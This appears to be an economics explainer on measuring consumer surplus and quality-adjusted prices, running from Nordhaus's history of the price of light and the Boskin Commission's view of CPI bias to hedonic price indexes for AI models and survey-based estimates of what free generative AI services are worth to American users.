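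The triangle formula can greatly understate the value of a good such as an antibiotic. Suppose a million people a year buy a course of antibiotics for $10, and a 10% price rise would reduce sales by 5%. The elasticity is 0.5, so the formula gives a surplus of $10 million and a reservation price of $30. But suppose 10,000 of those people would die without the drug and would each pay $50,000 for it. They alone gain almost $500 million. We could not learn this from the sales data, because none of them would stop buying if the price rose from $10 to $11. The $10 million is still a lower bound, but the actual surplus is about fifty times larger.

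The gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept also matters far more here. It is negligible for a cereal, but a sick person may refuse any amount of money to go without an antibiotic.

AI products include goods of both kinds. A new chatbot that resembles five others is like a new cereal, while a better version of an existing chatbot raises the separate question of how to adjust prices for quality. When AI does something that people used to pay a professional for, the professional's fee sets a ceiling on what they would pay for the AI's version. If an AI system writes a will for $20 and a lawyer charges $400 for an equally good one, nobody would pay more than $400 for the AI's version, so each customer gains between $0 and $380. There is no such ceiling when an AI system finds a treatment that no human researcher could have found.

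Recent research has made progress on the part of the problem that Bresnahan criticised. Borusyak, Caceres Bravo and Hull (2025), in *Estimating Demand with Recentered Instruments*, showed how to estimate demand from supply shocks without restricting how companies decide which products to launch. Earlier methods usually assume that product features are unrelated to hidden shifts in demand, which is doubtful when companies design products for markets they expect to grow. For AI, a suitable shock might be a chip shortage that raises one company's costs and not another's. The method should give better estimates of elasticities near the prices people already pay, but it can't show what they would do if the price were a hundred times higher.

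Data from before a product's launch would help too. Hausman's cereal data began after Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios was already on sale, so he had to use a model to estimate what people would have bought without it. Nevo points out that economists with data from before and after a launch may not need a model for that step, although other things will also have changed in the meantime. Where the earlier data don't exist, he suggests calculating a range of possible gains instead of a single figure. Researchers can also ask people how much they would accept to give up a service, which is the usual approach for free services.

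## How do price statistics allow for better quality?

Many of the things people buy are better than earlier versions of the same product. If this year's laptop costs 5% more than last year's and has twice the memory, buyers may be getting more for each dollar even though the price has gone up. Statisticians have to decide how much of such a price increase reflects better quality. That part counts as growth in real GDP, and the rest counts as inflation. Small mistakes in this split add up over time. If a family's pay and the price index both rise by 3% a year, but one percentage point of that measured inflation is really better quality, the family's living standard rises by 22% in twenty years while the statistics show no gain.

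### Two centuries of cheaper light

The economist William Nordhaus tested price indexes on lighting in his 1996 paper *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality*. Fires, candles and bulbs all give people light, which a meter can measure. Nordhaus experimented with wood fires and oil lamps himself, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. He measured light in lumen-hours (a lumen is a unit of light output). A candle gives off about 13 lumens, so it has to burn for about 77 hours to produce 1,000 lumen-hours.

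Nordhaus then worked out how long people had to work to get that much light. HumanProgress' *lighting costs near nothing now* reports his estimates that it took Palaeolithic people 58 hours, mostly gathering wood, and still took about five hours in 1800. By 1992 a compact fluorescent bulb gave 68 lumens per watt. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for 1,000 lumen-hours would cost about 0.15 cents, which someone on $10 an hour earns in half a second.

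Traditional price indexes missed most of the fall in the price of light. They followed the price of candles, then of gas or electricity, without comparing how much light a dollar bought from each. Even an accurate index of electricity prices would leave out better bulbs, which gave 26 times as much light per watt in 1992 as in 1883. Nordhaus concluded that traditional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. *Seven centuries of energy services*, a separate study of the United Kingdom, found that light there cost less than one three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800.

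If statisticians missed so much of the fall in the price of light, they may also have underestimated the growth of real wages. Gordon (2009) sets out Nordhaus's reasoning in *Apparel Prices 1914-1993 and the Hulten/Bruegel Paradox*. In official data, real wages rose by a factor of 13 to 18 between 1800 and 1992. If price indexes overstated inflation by 0.5% a year, the true factor would be about 40. At 1.4% a year, it would be about 190.

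Light is not typical, though, because potatoes and haircuts have changed much less. Nordhaus partly allowed for this by assuming a much smaller error for goods in general than the nearly 4% a year for light alone. But Charles Hulten, who commented on the study, pointed out that even 1.4% a year leads to absurd results. In Gordon's version of the argument, it implies that the median household in 1800 lived on $143 a year in 1992 prices, enough for 1.3 pounds of potatoes a day and nothing else. The lower rate of 0.5% only partly solves the problem, because by the same arithmetic the household could buy about six pounds of potatoes a day, enough to feed roughly one adult.

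Statisticians therefore can't have overstated inflation by this much for all goods over the whole two centuries, but they could have for some goods or for a few decades. Bresnahan and Gordon suggest a thought experiment that compares the 1893 and 1993 catalogues of the American retailer Sears. By official price indexes, a shopper in 1993 needed more than ten times as much money as in 1893 to live equally well. Bresnahan and Gordon, who did not run a survey, guess that most people comparing the catalogues would put the figure at three, five or seven times. If so, the official indexes overstated inflation by roughly 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year.

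### What happens when a laptop disappears from the shop?

The simplest way to hold quality constant is to follow the same product from month to month, which gives a matched-model index. Suppose a shop sells a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory for $1,000 in May. In June it no longer sells that laptop, but has a similar one with 32 gigabytes for $1,050. Statisticians can then no longer follow the same product. They often face this problem, because about a third of the items in the US CPI disappear in the course of a year.

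The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) describes five ways to deal with a replacement:

| Method | What the statistician does | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | Treats the two laptops as the same product | +5.0% |
| Imputation | Uses the average change for laptops still on sale, say a 1% fall | −1.0% |
| Overlap | Finds that the new laptop already cost $1,080 in May, and follows its price from there | −2.8% |
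| Cost estimate | Subtracts what the manufacturer says the extra memory cost, say $70 | −2.0% |
| Hedonic regression | Estimates from many laptops what the new one would have cost in May | −8.6% |

Hedonic regression takes the most work. The statistician collects the prices and features of several hundred laptops on sale in May, and finds the numbers a, b and c that best fit an equation such as

log(price) = a + b × log(memory) + c × log(speed)

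If b is 0.2, doubling the memory multiplies the price by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. A laptop like the new one would therefore have cost about $1,149 in May. It costs $1,050 in June, so its quality-adjusted price has fallen by 8.6%.

The overlap method assumes that the price gap between two products equals the difference in their quality. The Boskin Commission pointed out that this is wrong when the new model takes sales from the old one despite costing more. Buyers then evidently value the improvement at more than the gap. But the method can also exaggerate quality. If the shop cuts the old laptop to $800 to clear its shelves, the index records a 20% fall, and then the whole $280 gap between the old and new laptops counts as better quality. Krusell (1997), in *Commentary*, discusses Hulten's warning that linking products in this way may overstate quality gains.

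Matched-model indexes miss price changes that happen when one model replaces another. New computers usually offer more for the money, so these indexes overstate inflation for computers. Gordon found that they understate it for clothes. He compared dresses in Sears catalogues from 1914 onwards and found that prices tended to rise when styles changed. His hedonic index for dresses rose 2.9% a year faster than a matched-model index built from the same catalogues. He saw no sign that the dresses had improved, and thought the 1914 dresses often had better fabrics.

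Hedonic indexes have problems of their own. They cover only the features that statisticians can list and measure, and those features may not make a product more useful. Bresnahan and Gordon complained that more complex software used up much of the extra speed and memory of new computers. If next year's word processor needs twice the memory to do the same job, the buyer of the 32-gigabyte laptop has gained nothing from it, but the index still shows a price fall of 8.6%. (The same difficulty arises with AI models, since a higher test score need not mean more useful work.)

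A post on Econlib makes a similar complaint about the US price index for televisions, which has fallen by about 98% since 1959. The complaint is that a modern set is unlikely to be 50 times as useful as an old one. The index does not quite imply that. A 98% fall means that features which cost $500 in 1959 would cost $10 now, and this could be true even if viewers enjoy television only slightly more. The complaint is stronger when nobody sells the basic version any more, because buyers then have to pay for the extra features even if they don't want them.

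### The Boskin Commission

In 1995 a US Senate committee asked a commission of five economists, led by Michael Boskin, to estimate how far the CPI overstated increases in the cost of living. Social Security benefits and tax brackets rise with the CPI, so overstating it costs the government a lot of money. The commission put the error at 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Of the 1.1 points, 0.6 came from not fully counting new products and better quality, 0.4 from ignoring how people switch to goods that have become relatively cheaper, and 0.1 from ignoring the move to discount shops.

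The commission reached the 0.6 figure by dividing consumer spending into 27 categories and estimating an error for each. It had good evidence for some categories, such as personal computers. These were getting at least 25% cheaper every year, but this had no effect on the CPI, which still used spending patterns from 1982–84, when households bought hardly any computers. For other categories, the commission relied on judgment. For food, it asked how much shoppers would pay to choose from a modern supermarket's range instead of the range of thirty years earlier. Its answer for most food was 10%, which it called conservative. Spread over the thirty years, this gave an error of 0.3% a year.

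The BLS, which produces the CPI, objected that it could not build a monthly index out of estimates like this one. Other critics said the commission had generalised too readily from one product to another and paid too little attention to things that had got worse. The New York Review of Books reported that some economists thought the BLS might already be overestimating improvements in quality. Jerry Hausman and Nordhaus, however, thought the commission had been too cautious about new products.

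The commission's members replied that assuming no error in an unstudied category is also a judgment, and probably a worse one. That is fair, but it doesn't make the 10% for supermarkets more reliable. The overall figure is best treated as an informed guess.

Robert Gordon, who had sat on the commission, revised its estimates ten years later in *The Boskin Commission Report* (Gordon 2006). He lowered the estimated error due to quality and new products from 0.6 to 0.4 points, mainly because his research on dresses and rents suggested that the CPI had understated inflation in those categories. But he raised the estimated total error to 1.2 or 1.3 points because people switched between goods more than the commission had thought. He estimated that improvements to the CPI had reduced the error to about 0.8 points by 2006, not counting the full value of new inventions and longer lives. Brent Moulton,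 a former senior official at the BEA, later estimated it at 0.85 points, according to the Sun Journal.

### Did better products hide a productivity boom?

Imputation works if the prices of products that vanish would have changed as much as the prices of those that survive. But products often vanish because a competitor brings out something better or cheaper. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much American growth the statistics miss as a result.

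Their 2018 working paper gives an example in which 80% of products do not improve and rise in price by 4%. Another 10% are improved by their own makers, and their quality-adjusted prices fall by 6%. The remaining 10% are replaced by better products from competitors, also with a 6% fall in quality-adjusted prices. True inflation is 2%. Statisticians who impute the last group's price change from the other two get 2.9%, so they understate growth by 0.9 percentage points.

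Nobody can observe the missing quality directly, so Aghion and colleagues inferred it from market shares. If new products are better value than old ones, the old ones should lose customers. They used the same logic as Feenstra's correction for new varieties:

missing growth = log(survivors' share before / survivors' share now) / (σ − 1)

If σ, again the elasticity of substitution, is 3 and the survivors' share shrinks by 1% in a year, statisticians have missed about 0.5% of growth. There are no sales data by product for the whole economy, so the economists used employment at individual workplaces, including shops, restaurants and factories. They assumed that new products come from new workplaces, and left out each workplace until it was five years old.

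They found that statisticians had missed 0.54 percentage points of growth a year between 1983 and 2013. More than 60% of this came from shops, hotels and restaurants, and very little from manufacturing. The table shows annual growth in productivity, meaning output growth beyond what extra labour and capital explain:

| | Measured (%) | Missed (points) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–1995 | 1.80 | 0.52 | 2.32 |
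| 1996–2005 | 2.68 | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| 2006–2013 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 1.63 |

Measured productivity growth slowed sharply after 2005, as smartphones and online services were spreading. On these estimates, mismeasurement explains only about a tenth of the slowdown, although many people suspected that growth had continued unmeasured. Missing half a point of growth every year lowers measured growth equally in all periods, so mismeasurement can explain a fall only if the error grows. The estimated error grew by 0.17 points, while measured growth fell by 1.70.

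The half-point estimate is uncertain. It drops to 0.23 points if new workplaces count from the day they open. Another method, which does not assume that new products need new workplaces, gives about 1 point. A new restaurant may also gain customers because people have moved nearby, not because it is better than the old ones. But in both alternative estimates, the error shrinks after 2005.

Other economists looked at information technology and reached the same conclusion. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson noted that productivity slowed in many countries, and no more in those where information technology was most important. In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found that statisticians had also underestimated improvements in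 computers before the slowdown, when the United States made more of them. Correcting the figures therefore adds more to growth before the slowdown than after it began.

If growth looks weak as AI spreads, anyone who blames the statistics will need to show that the errors have grown. They could grow, as they did in the information sector, which includes software. The growth that statisticians missed there rose from 0.9 points a year in 1996–2005 to 1.9 in 2006–2013. Because the sector employed so few people, this added only 0.04 points a year to the error for the whole economy in the later period. If AI brings similar errors to much larger sectors, the effect could be far greater.

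### Services, where quality is the result

Many of the improvements AI may bring are in services such as medicine, education and law. Patients pay a hospital to get better, but until 1997 the CPI tracked the prices of things like a day in a hospital bed. Suppose the price of a bed rises from $1,000 to $1,500 a day, while a new technique shortens the stay from five days to two. The bill falls from $5,000 to $3,000, but an index that tracks the daily price shows a 50% rise.

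The BLS then began tracking the price of whole treatments for particular diseases. This accounts for shorter hospital stays, but not for whether patients live longer. The Boskin Commission reports that a traditional price index for heart-attack care rose by 3.3% a year between 1983 and 1994. When David Cutler and colleagues allowed for the extra life that new treatments gave patients, the index fell by 1.1% a year. Over the eleven years, the price rose 43% by the first measure and fell 11% by the second.

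Suppose, as a simplified example, that treating a heart attack used to cost $20,000 and now costs $28,000, but patients live four months longer as a result. If a year of life is worth $30,000, the extra months are worth $10,000. Subtracting this from the new price gives an adjusted price of $18,000, which is 10% lower than before. If a year of life is worth only $15,000, the adjusted price is $23,000, which is 15% higher. The Boskin Commission called the value that Cutler and his colleagues put on longer life conservative, and a higher value would have made the price fall faster.

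Researchers have found similar gaps for other treatments. A traditional price index for cataract surgery rose ninefold between 1969 and 1993, while one that allowed for better methods only tripled. But these studies tend to cover treatments that have improved a lot, so the gaps may be smaller in the rest of medicine.

Statisticians also have to be sure that the treatment caused the improvement. If heart-attack patients live longer partly because fewer of them smoke, that part of the gain shouldn't count as a fall in the price of hospital care. And they have to treat losses the same way as gains. The Boskin Commission noted that the arrival of AIDS raised the cost of staying healthy. An index that ignored this but counted better AIDS drugs as an improvement would show that the epidemic had made people better off.

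Services can also get worse without a change in price. Suppose a bank replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot and keeps its fees the same. The price index would not change, whether the chatbot raised the time customers spend on a problem from ten minutes to an hour or cut it from an hour to ten minutes. To tell these cases apart, statisticians would need to know how long customers spent and whether their problems were solved, but banks have little reason to publish this information.

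Hospitals at least record who survives, but the results of education take much longer to appear. If a school gives its pupils an AI tutor, their test scores may go up within a year, but it could take decades to find out whether they learned anything that made their lives better.

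## Has AI become cheaper once quality is held constant?

Changes in the price of AI services are hard to measure because new models appear often and differ greatly in quality. Companies that sell AI to software developers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often only part of a word. It is easy to compare the price of a million tokens last year with the price now, but the tokens come from different models, and the newer model may be able to do much more.

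In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tried to hold quality constant when measuring the prices of AI models that produce text and code, using 21,024 posted prices and 4,605 scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI. Between January 2025 and July 2026, a matched-model index, which follows each model's own price, fell by 7% a year. A hedonic index, which adjusts for how capable the models are, fell by 40% a year.

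Zhu reports these rates in logarithms, as 0.07 and 0.51. A fall of x in logs is a proportional fall of 1 − e⁻ˣ, so the hedonic rate of 0.51 is a fall of 40% a year. Its 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.89, or from 10% to 59% a year.

### Putting AI models on one scale

No single benchmark can measure quality for the whole market. Old benchmarks become too easy, and testers rarely go back and run new ones on old models. So Zhu estimated one capability number, θ, for each of 782 models from all of its scores together. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners often need to compare pupils who sat different exams. Apart from random error, it assumes that

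log(s / (1 − s)) = a × (θ − d)

Here s is the share of a benchmark that the model gets right, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Zhu sets a at 1 and d at 0 for GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. A model with a capability of 0 should get 50% of the questions right, a model at 1 should get 73%, and a model at 2 should get 88%. On a benchmark with the same a but a difficulty of 2, the model at 2 would get 50%.

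A computer can find the values that best fit all the scores, as long as enough models have scores on more than one test. Ten benchmarks provide most of the links between old models and new ones. Each has at least ten scores for models released before July 2024 and ten for later ones. Zhu fitted these "anchors" first and then placed everything else relative to them.

The hedonic index comes from a second equation, which relates price to capability:

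log(price) = α + β × θ + δₜ

β measures how much more a more capable model costs in the same month, and δₜ is the general level of prices in month t for a given capability. When δₜ falls, AI has become cheaper at constant quality. Because β changed over time, Zhu estimated the equation over successive 13-month windows and chained the results together.

The average posted price rose by about 7% a year. But the models on sale became much more capable, and at the going rate for capability, this improvement would have raised prices by about 79% a year. Dividing 1.07 by 1.79 gives 0.60, so the quality-adjusted price fell by 40% a year, entirely because the models improved.

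Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano entered the data. The prices of models already on sale hardly changed in those months, so the matched-model index did not capture the drop, just as such indexes used to miss price declines that came with better computers. From January to July 2026, the central estimate is that the hedonic index rose 5%, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise.

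With so few large movements, the estimate depends on the choice of dates. Starting a month later would lower the annual fall to 35%, and adding August 2026 would raise it to 52%. Zhu left August out after seeing the result, which would normally be suspicious, but the decision looks right because the August prices came from live web pages and all the earlier ones from archived pages, and most models priced in both July and August cost the same in each.

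Buyers, though, care about the cost of a finished task, which depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price per token. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses four times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. Zhu therefore also multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. One version of the resulting index rose by 36% a year, another rose by 120%, and a third fell by 38%, but the uncertainty interval for each included no change. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. These data can't show whether a completed task has become cheaper.

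### Why the distances between models matter

AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination. A model that has already seen the answers will score above its real ability.

Zhu could test nine of the ten anchors, and on six of them newer models scored differently from what their other results would predict. This pattern fits contamination but doesn't prove it, since newer models differ from older ones in many ways. A better test would compare models released before and after a benchmark's publication, but seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly all the models.

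Removing the six suspect anchors left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. But it reduced the estimated price fall. The table gives annual falls for three ways of dealing with uncertainty about each model's capability:

| | All ten anchors | Without the six suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Draw random values that fit the scores | 40% | 29% |
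| Move uncertain estimates towards the average | 53% | 30% |
| Treat the best estimates as exact | 59% | 32% |

An invented example shows how two scales can rank models identically and still give different price falls:

| | Price | Capability on scale A | Capability on scale B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, this year | $1 | 1 | 1 |
| Large model, this year | $2 | 2 | 3 |
| New model, next year | $2 | 3 | 4 |

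On scale A, one extra point of capability doubles the price, so the new model would have cost $4 this year. It costs $2, a fall of 50%. On scale B, doubling the price takes two points, so the new model would have cost about $2.83, and the fall is only 29%. Something similar happened in Zhu's data when the suspect anchors were removed. The measured improvement in models stayed about the same, but under two of the three methods each unit of capability added only about half as much to the price.

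Zhu chose the random-draw method before estimating anything, but it blurs the link between capability and price and so tends to understate the fall in price. With that method, the effect of removing the anchors is also small enough to be due to chance. Zhu does not know which method is correct. In every version, the central estimate is that prices fell much faster than the 7% estimated from matched models, but without the suspect anchors, two of the three intervals are also consistent with no fall.

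### Why other studies find much faster falls

Other researchers have tracked the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. In 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions had fallen 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found falls of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises a newer Epoch AI study, which puts the fall at 13-fold a year. In one of the study's examples, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond dropped from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under eighteen months.

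The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has built a quality-adjusted indicator that covers several types of AI. According to Zhu, it fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 58% a year. The differences between all these estimates are easier to see in dollars:

| | What it follows | What $100 of AI costs a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Each model's own price | $93 |
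| Zhu, hedonic index | All posted prices, adjusted for capability | $60 |
| OECD | Prices adjusted for models' features | $42 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | $10 to $20 |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | $8 |
| Epoch AI (2025) | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | $0.11 to $11 |

These numbers can all be right because they measure different things. Suppose the only model on sale this year scores 75% and costs $10 per million tokens. Next year it still costs $10, but a small new model also scores 75% and costs $1, and the best new model scores 90% and costs $12. A buyer who only needs 75% now pays a tenth as much, while a buyer who always wants the best pays 20% more for a better model. A matched-model index doesn't change, and a hedonic index probably shows a change somewhere in between, because it uses all the prices.

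Zhu's main index also gives equal weight to popular models and models that nobody uses, because sales figures for the whole market aren't public. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, a simpler hedonic index fell sevenfold in a year with equal weights, and about 21-fold when Zhu weighted the models by use. Those rates are close to the ones from fixed-score studies, so old listings with few customers may explain part of the gap. But the 56 models come from one marketplace in one year.

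Roodman and Bye report that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model has only just reached it, but less than 5-fold a year two years later, so studies of recently reached scores will find faster falls. The studies also cover different periods, since Epoch AI's newer study begins in 2023 and Zhu's main index in January 2025. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, used data from 2020 to 2026 and found that token prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Those are annual falls of 47% and 36%, close to Zhu's hedonic estimate.

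Fixed-score studies probably overstate the fall in price for most buyers. They treat two models with the same score as equally good, but a small model can match a larger one on science questions and be worse at everything else. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy and say their numbers are not exact. Some of the progress at the high end of the market is also expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best scores on GPQA Diamond improved much more slowly when they capped the cost of running a model on the test.

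### How US statisticians price software

The choice of price index could greatly affect measured growth in real GDP. Suppose households spend 0.5% of GDP on AI services and this amount doesn't change for a year. If the price of AI falls by 7%, real growth is about 0.04 percentage points higher than if the price had stayed the same. If the price falls by 40%, growth is about 0.26 points higher, and if it falls to a thirteenth of its starting level, growth is more than one point higher. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, puts quality-adjusted AI growth at more than twentyfold a year, which would substantially change the national accounts if statisticians adopted it.

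Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) explain in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, a note for the Federal Reserve, that the BLS tracks the prices of matched models of software for the CPI and makes no explicit adjustment for quality. The BEA then uses the same index to calculate real consumer spending on software. The index had fallen by about 5% a year for decades, but between November 2025 and March 2026 it rose at an annual rate of 73%, or about 20% in four months.

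Matched models worked better when companies sold software in versions. A new version pushed down the price of the old one, and the index included that discount. Companies now sell subscriptions to software that they update continuously, so there is often no old version to discount. If a company adds an AI assistant to its spreadsheet program and raises the subscription from $10 to $12, the index records a 20% price rise. It records the same rise however useful the assistant is, though 20% is accurate for subscribers who never wanted it.

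To see how much quality might matter, Barbarino and colleagues compared three recent AI models with earlier models from the same companies on a range of benchmarks. Scores had improved by an average of 39% in about four months. They calculated that if a quarter of that improvement reached consumer software, its annual price increase would fall from 74% to 31%. By the same method, it would fall to about 2% if half did. They offer this only as an illustration, and the result depends almost entirely on the share that reaches consumers, which they had to assume. A percentage gain in scores is also a poor measure of quality. A model that goes from 90% to 99% improves its score by only 10% but makes a tenth as many mistakes.

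They attribute up to another quarter of the surge to flash drives and blank discs, which the BLS includes in this category and the BEA does not. AI data centres need so much memory that flash drives rose about 70% in price in the same four months. But this explanation is inconsistent with their own estimates that accessories as a group rose at an annual rate of 71% and software at 74%. An index without the accessories would have risen just as fast.

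In Brookings' *Counting AI*, Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson propose that the BLS and BEA develop experimental price measures for software, which could adjust for quality using benchmark scores, reliability data or user satisfaction ratings. Zhu's results support trying this but suggest keeping such measures out of GDP for now, because an experimental index can be published with a range from 29% to 59%, while GDP has to be a single number. Zhu also recommends that agencies check the distances between scores on any capability scale and collect monthly token counts to track the price of completed tasks.

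### What cheaper capability is worth

Nordhaus could learn something about living standards from the price of light because people want light, but they don't want benchmark points for their own sake. Zhu's index counts next year's model as better value if it can solve harder physics problems, even though someone who uses a chatbot only to correct her spelling gains nothing from that improvement. For a patient whose doctor can now identify a rare disease, the same improvement could be worth far more than any change in the price of tokens.

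Most users pay a fixed monthly fee or nothing, rather than paying by the token, so they benefit from lower token prices only if the company gives them a better model or lets them use it more. Where investors are covering an AI company's losses, part of what users gain from low prices is money that the investors lose.

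## What are free AI services worth to the people who use them?

Most people who use AI chatbots pay nothing for them, so economists have no sales figures to help estimate what the chatbots are worth. Instead, they can offer people money to go without. If a woman refuses $20 to give up chatbots for a month but would take $50, a month of access is worth between $20 and $50 to her.

### Adding free goods to GDP

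Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *GDP-B*, use amounts like these to build a companion to GDP that includes the benefit consumers get from new and free goods. In the simpler of their two methods, they take nominal GDP and add the money that users would need to be equally well off without the good. They then adjust the total for inflation with the ordinary GDP price index. For a good that did not exist in the first year, this gives

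GDP-B growth = real GDP growth + V / (GDP₀ × P)

Here V is the total amount users would need in the final year, GDP₀ is nominal GDP in the first year, and P is the ratio of final-year prices to first-year prices.

The economists' main example is Facebook, which launched in 2004. The figures come from an earlier version of the paper, *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023). In 2017 Facebook had 202 million American users, and the median user would have needed about $506 to give it up for a year, so V was $102 billion. Nominal GDP in 2003 was $11.51 trillion, and prices rose by 31% from then to 2017. Facebook therefore adds 0.68 percentage points to growth over those fourteen years, or 0.05 points a year, while official growth averaged 1.83% a year.

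The $506 a year comes from a choice experiment with 2,885 Facebook users. The researchers offered each user a randomly assigned amount, between $1 and $1,000, to stay off Facebook for a month. The share of people who refused each amount gives a demand curve, which supplies the missing price. The median was $42.17 a month, or $506 a year. To make people take the choice seriously, the researchers carried out one in every 200 decisions, and paid those who had accepted only if they stayed logged out for 30 days. Someone who lied could therefore lose Facebook for too little money, or keep it when she would have preferred the cash.

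The other method adds a reservation price, as Hicks proposed. To estimate it, the researchers drew a straight line through the shares of people who kept Facebook at each offer and extended the line to the price at which nobody would keep Facebook. By this method, Facebook adds 0.11 points a year. But they left out the $1 and $1,000 offers because a few careless answers at the extremes could distort the line. Their line implies that nobody would refuse about $233 a month, yet more than a fifth of people offered $1,000 refused it. With every offer included, Facebook's contribution to American welfare between 2003 and 2017 rises from $231 billion to $1,013 billion. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why traditional economic measures miss billions in value*, a summary from one author's university, gives both figures as the range in the published paper.

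The researchers also valued a single feature, the smartphone camera, with 213 students at a Dutch university. Each student named the least they would accept to go without their phone's cameras for a month. For one student in 50, the researchers drew a random price. If it was higher than the student's figure, the student received that amount and gave up the cameras. Otherwise the student kept the cameras and got nothing. Under these rules, students do best by answering honestly. A student who values her cameras at €70 but asks for €100 will miss the chance to trade them for €85 if that is the price drawn, and if she asks for €50 she may have to give them up for €60. The researchers sealed the cameras with signed tape that broke if anyone peeled it off.

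The median value students placed on their smartphone cameras was about €68 a month, with a 95% interval from €34 to €137. Analysts estimate that the cameras in the best phones cost $20 to $35 to make. If all 12 million Dutch smartphone users valued their cameras as much as the students did, including that value would add 0.21 percentage points a year to growth. The abstract of the paper's 2023 version gives 0.63 points, but the calculations in that version support 0.21. The estimate is rough because students may care more about their cameras than other people do.

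### Would you give up AI for a month?

Several of the same economists have now applied this approach to AI. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for money. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. The researchers recruited people online, with quotas to match the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, and screened out anyone who had never used generative AI. They analysed 1,491 answers from July 2025 and 1,908 from March 2026.

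They then fitted a logit model, a standard way to relate a yes-or-no answer to a number. It assumes that

share who refuse an offer of p dollars = 1 / (1 + (p/m)ᵇ)

In this formula, m is the median value, the offer that half of users refuse, and b is how quickly refusals decline as the offer rises. The mean value is the area under this curve. The researchers measured the area only up to $500, so a user who would want $5,000 counts as wanting $500. They multiplied the mean by twelve months and by the number of users, which they took from a separate survey of AI use among adults.

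| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

People who used AI regularly valued it much more than those who used it rarely, with a median value about $37 higher. Men, older people and those who used AI at work also valued it more, while a college degree made no clear difference.

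The paper gives two figures for the 2025 median, $3.39 in its table of results and $2.27 in parts of its text. The median rose about threefold or about fivefold in eight months, depending on which figure is correct. Both figures are very low, and the median in a smaller survey in December 2024 was 52 cents.

The totals also depend on who counts as a user. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), a post on an economics blog, discusses an earlier estimate of $97 billion by Collis and Brynjolfsson. They used the same mean of $98 but multiplied it by 82 million users instead of 99 million.

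Nguyen's web page *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the results, adds a survey of 2,000 people from July 2026. The total had risen to $183 billion, but the value per user had fallen slightly since March, so all of the growth came from new users. The value per user may have fallen because people who start using AI late need it less than those who started early. Such a small drop could also be chance.

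American GDP is more than $30 trillion a year, so an increase of $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026 would add roughly 0.2 percentage points to a year's growth in GDP-B. This is several times what the same economists found for Facebook, but still far from the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The survey covers only what users get from the tools directly, so if AI discovers a new drug, the patients' gain will not appear in these figures.

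Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with $14.2 billion, an estimate of what consumers worldwide paid for these tools in 2025. They conclude that users receive most of the benefit. This fits Nordhaus's estimate, reported in NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, that innovators captured only about 2.2% of the total gains from innovation in the postwar American economy. But Nordhaus measured profits, while the $14.2 billion is revenue. An AI company that loses money on its users has a negative share of the gains for now, and it may later raise its prices or put advertisements in its answers.

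### How much depends on a few users?

The mean value that users placed on free AI services in March 2026 was eleven times the median. The mean is the right figure for calculating a total, because a total has to include the people who value the services most. But how much those people value them is the hardest to measure, because the survey stops at $500.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not report b, but only a value of about 0.41 gives both the published median of $11.48 and the mean of $124.50 when values are capped at $500. On that curve, about 18% of users would refuse $500. Counted at $500 each, they contribute $88, or 70%, of the mean. The 71% of users with values below $100 contribute only 7%.

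The choice of cap therefore largely determines the answer. The paper reports only the $500 row of this table, and the other rows follow from the same curve:

| Highest value counted | Mean per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $64 | $89 billion |
| $500 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |
| $5,000 | about $590 | about $815 billion |

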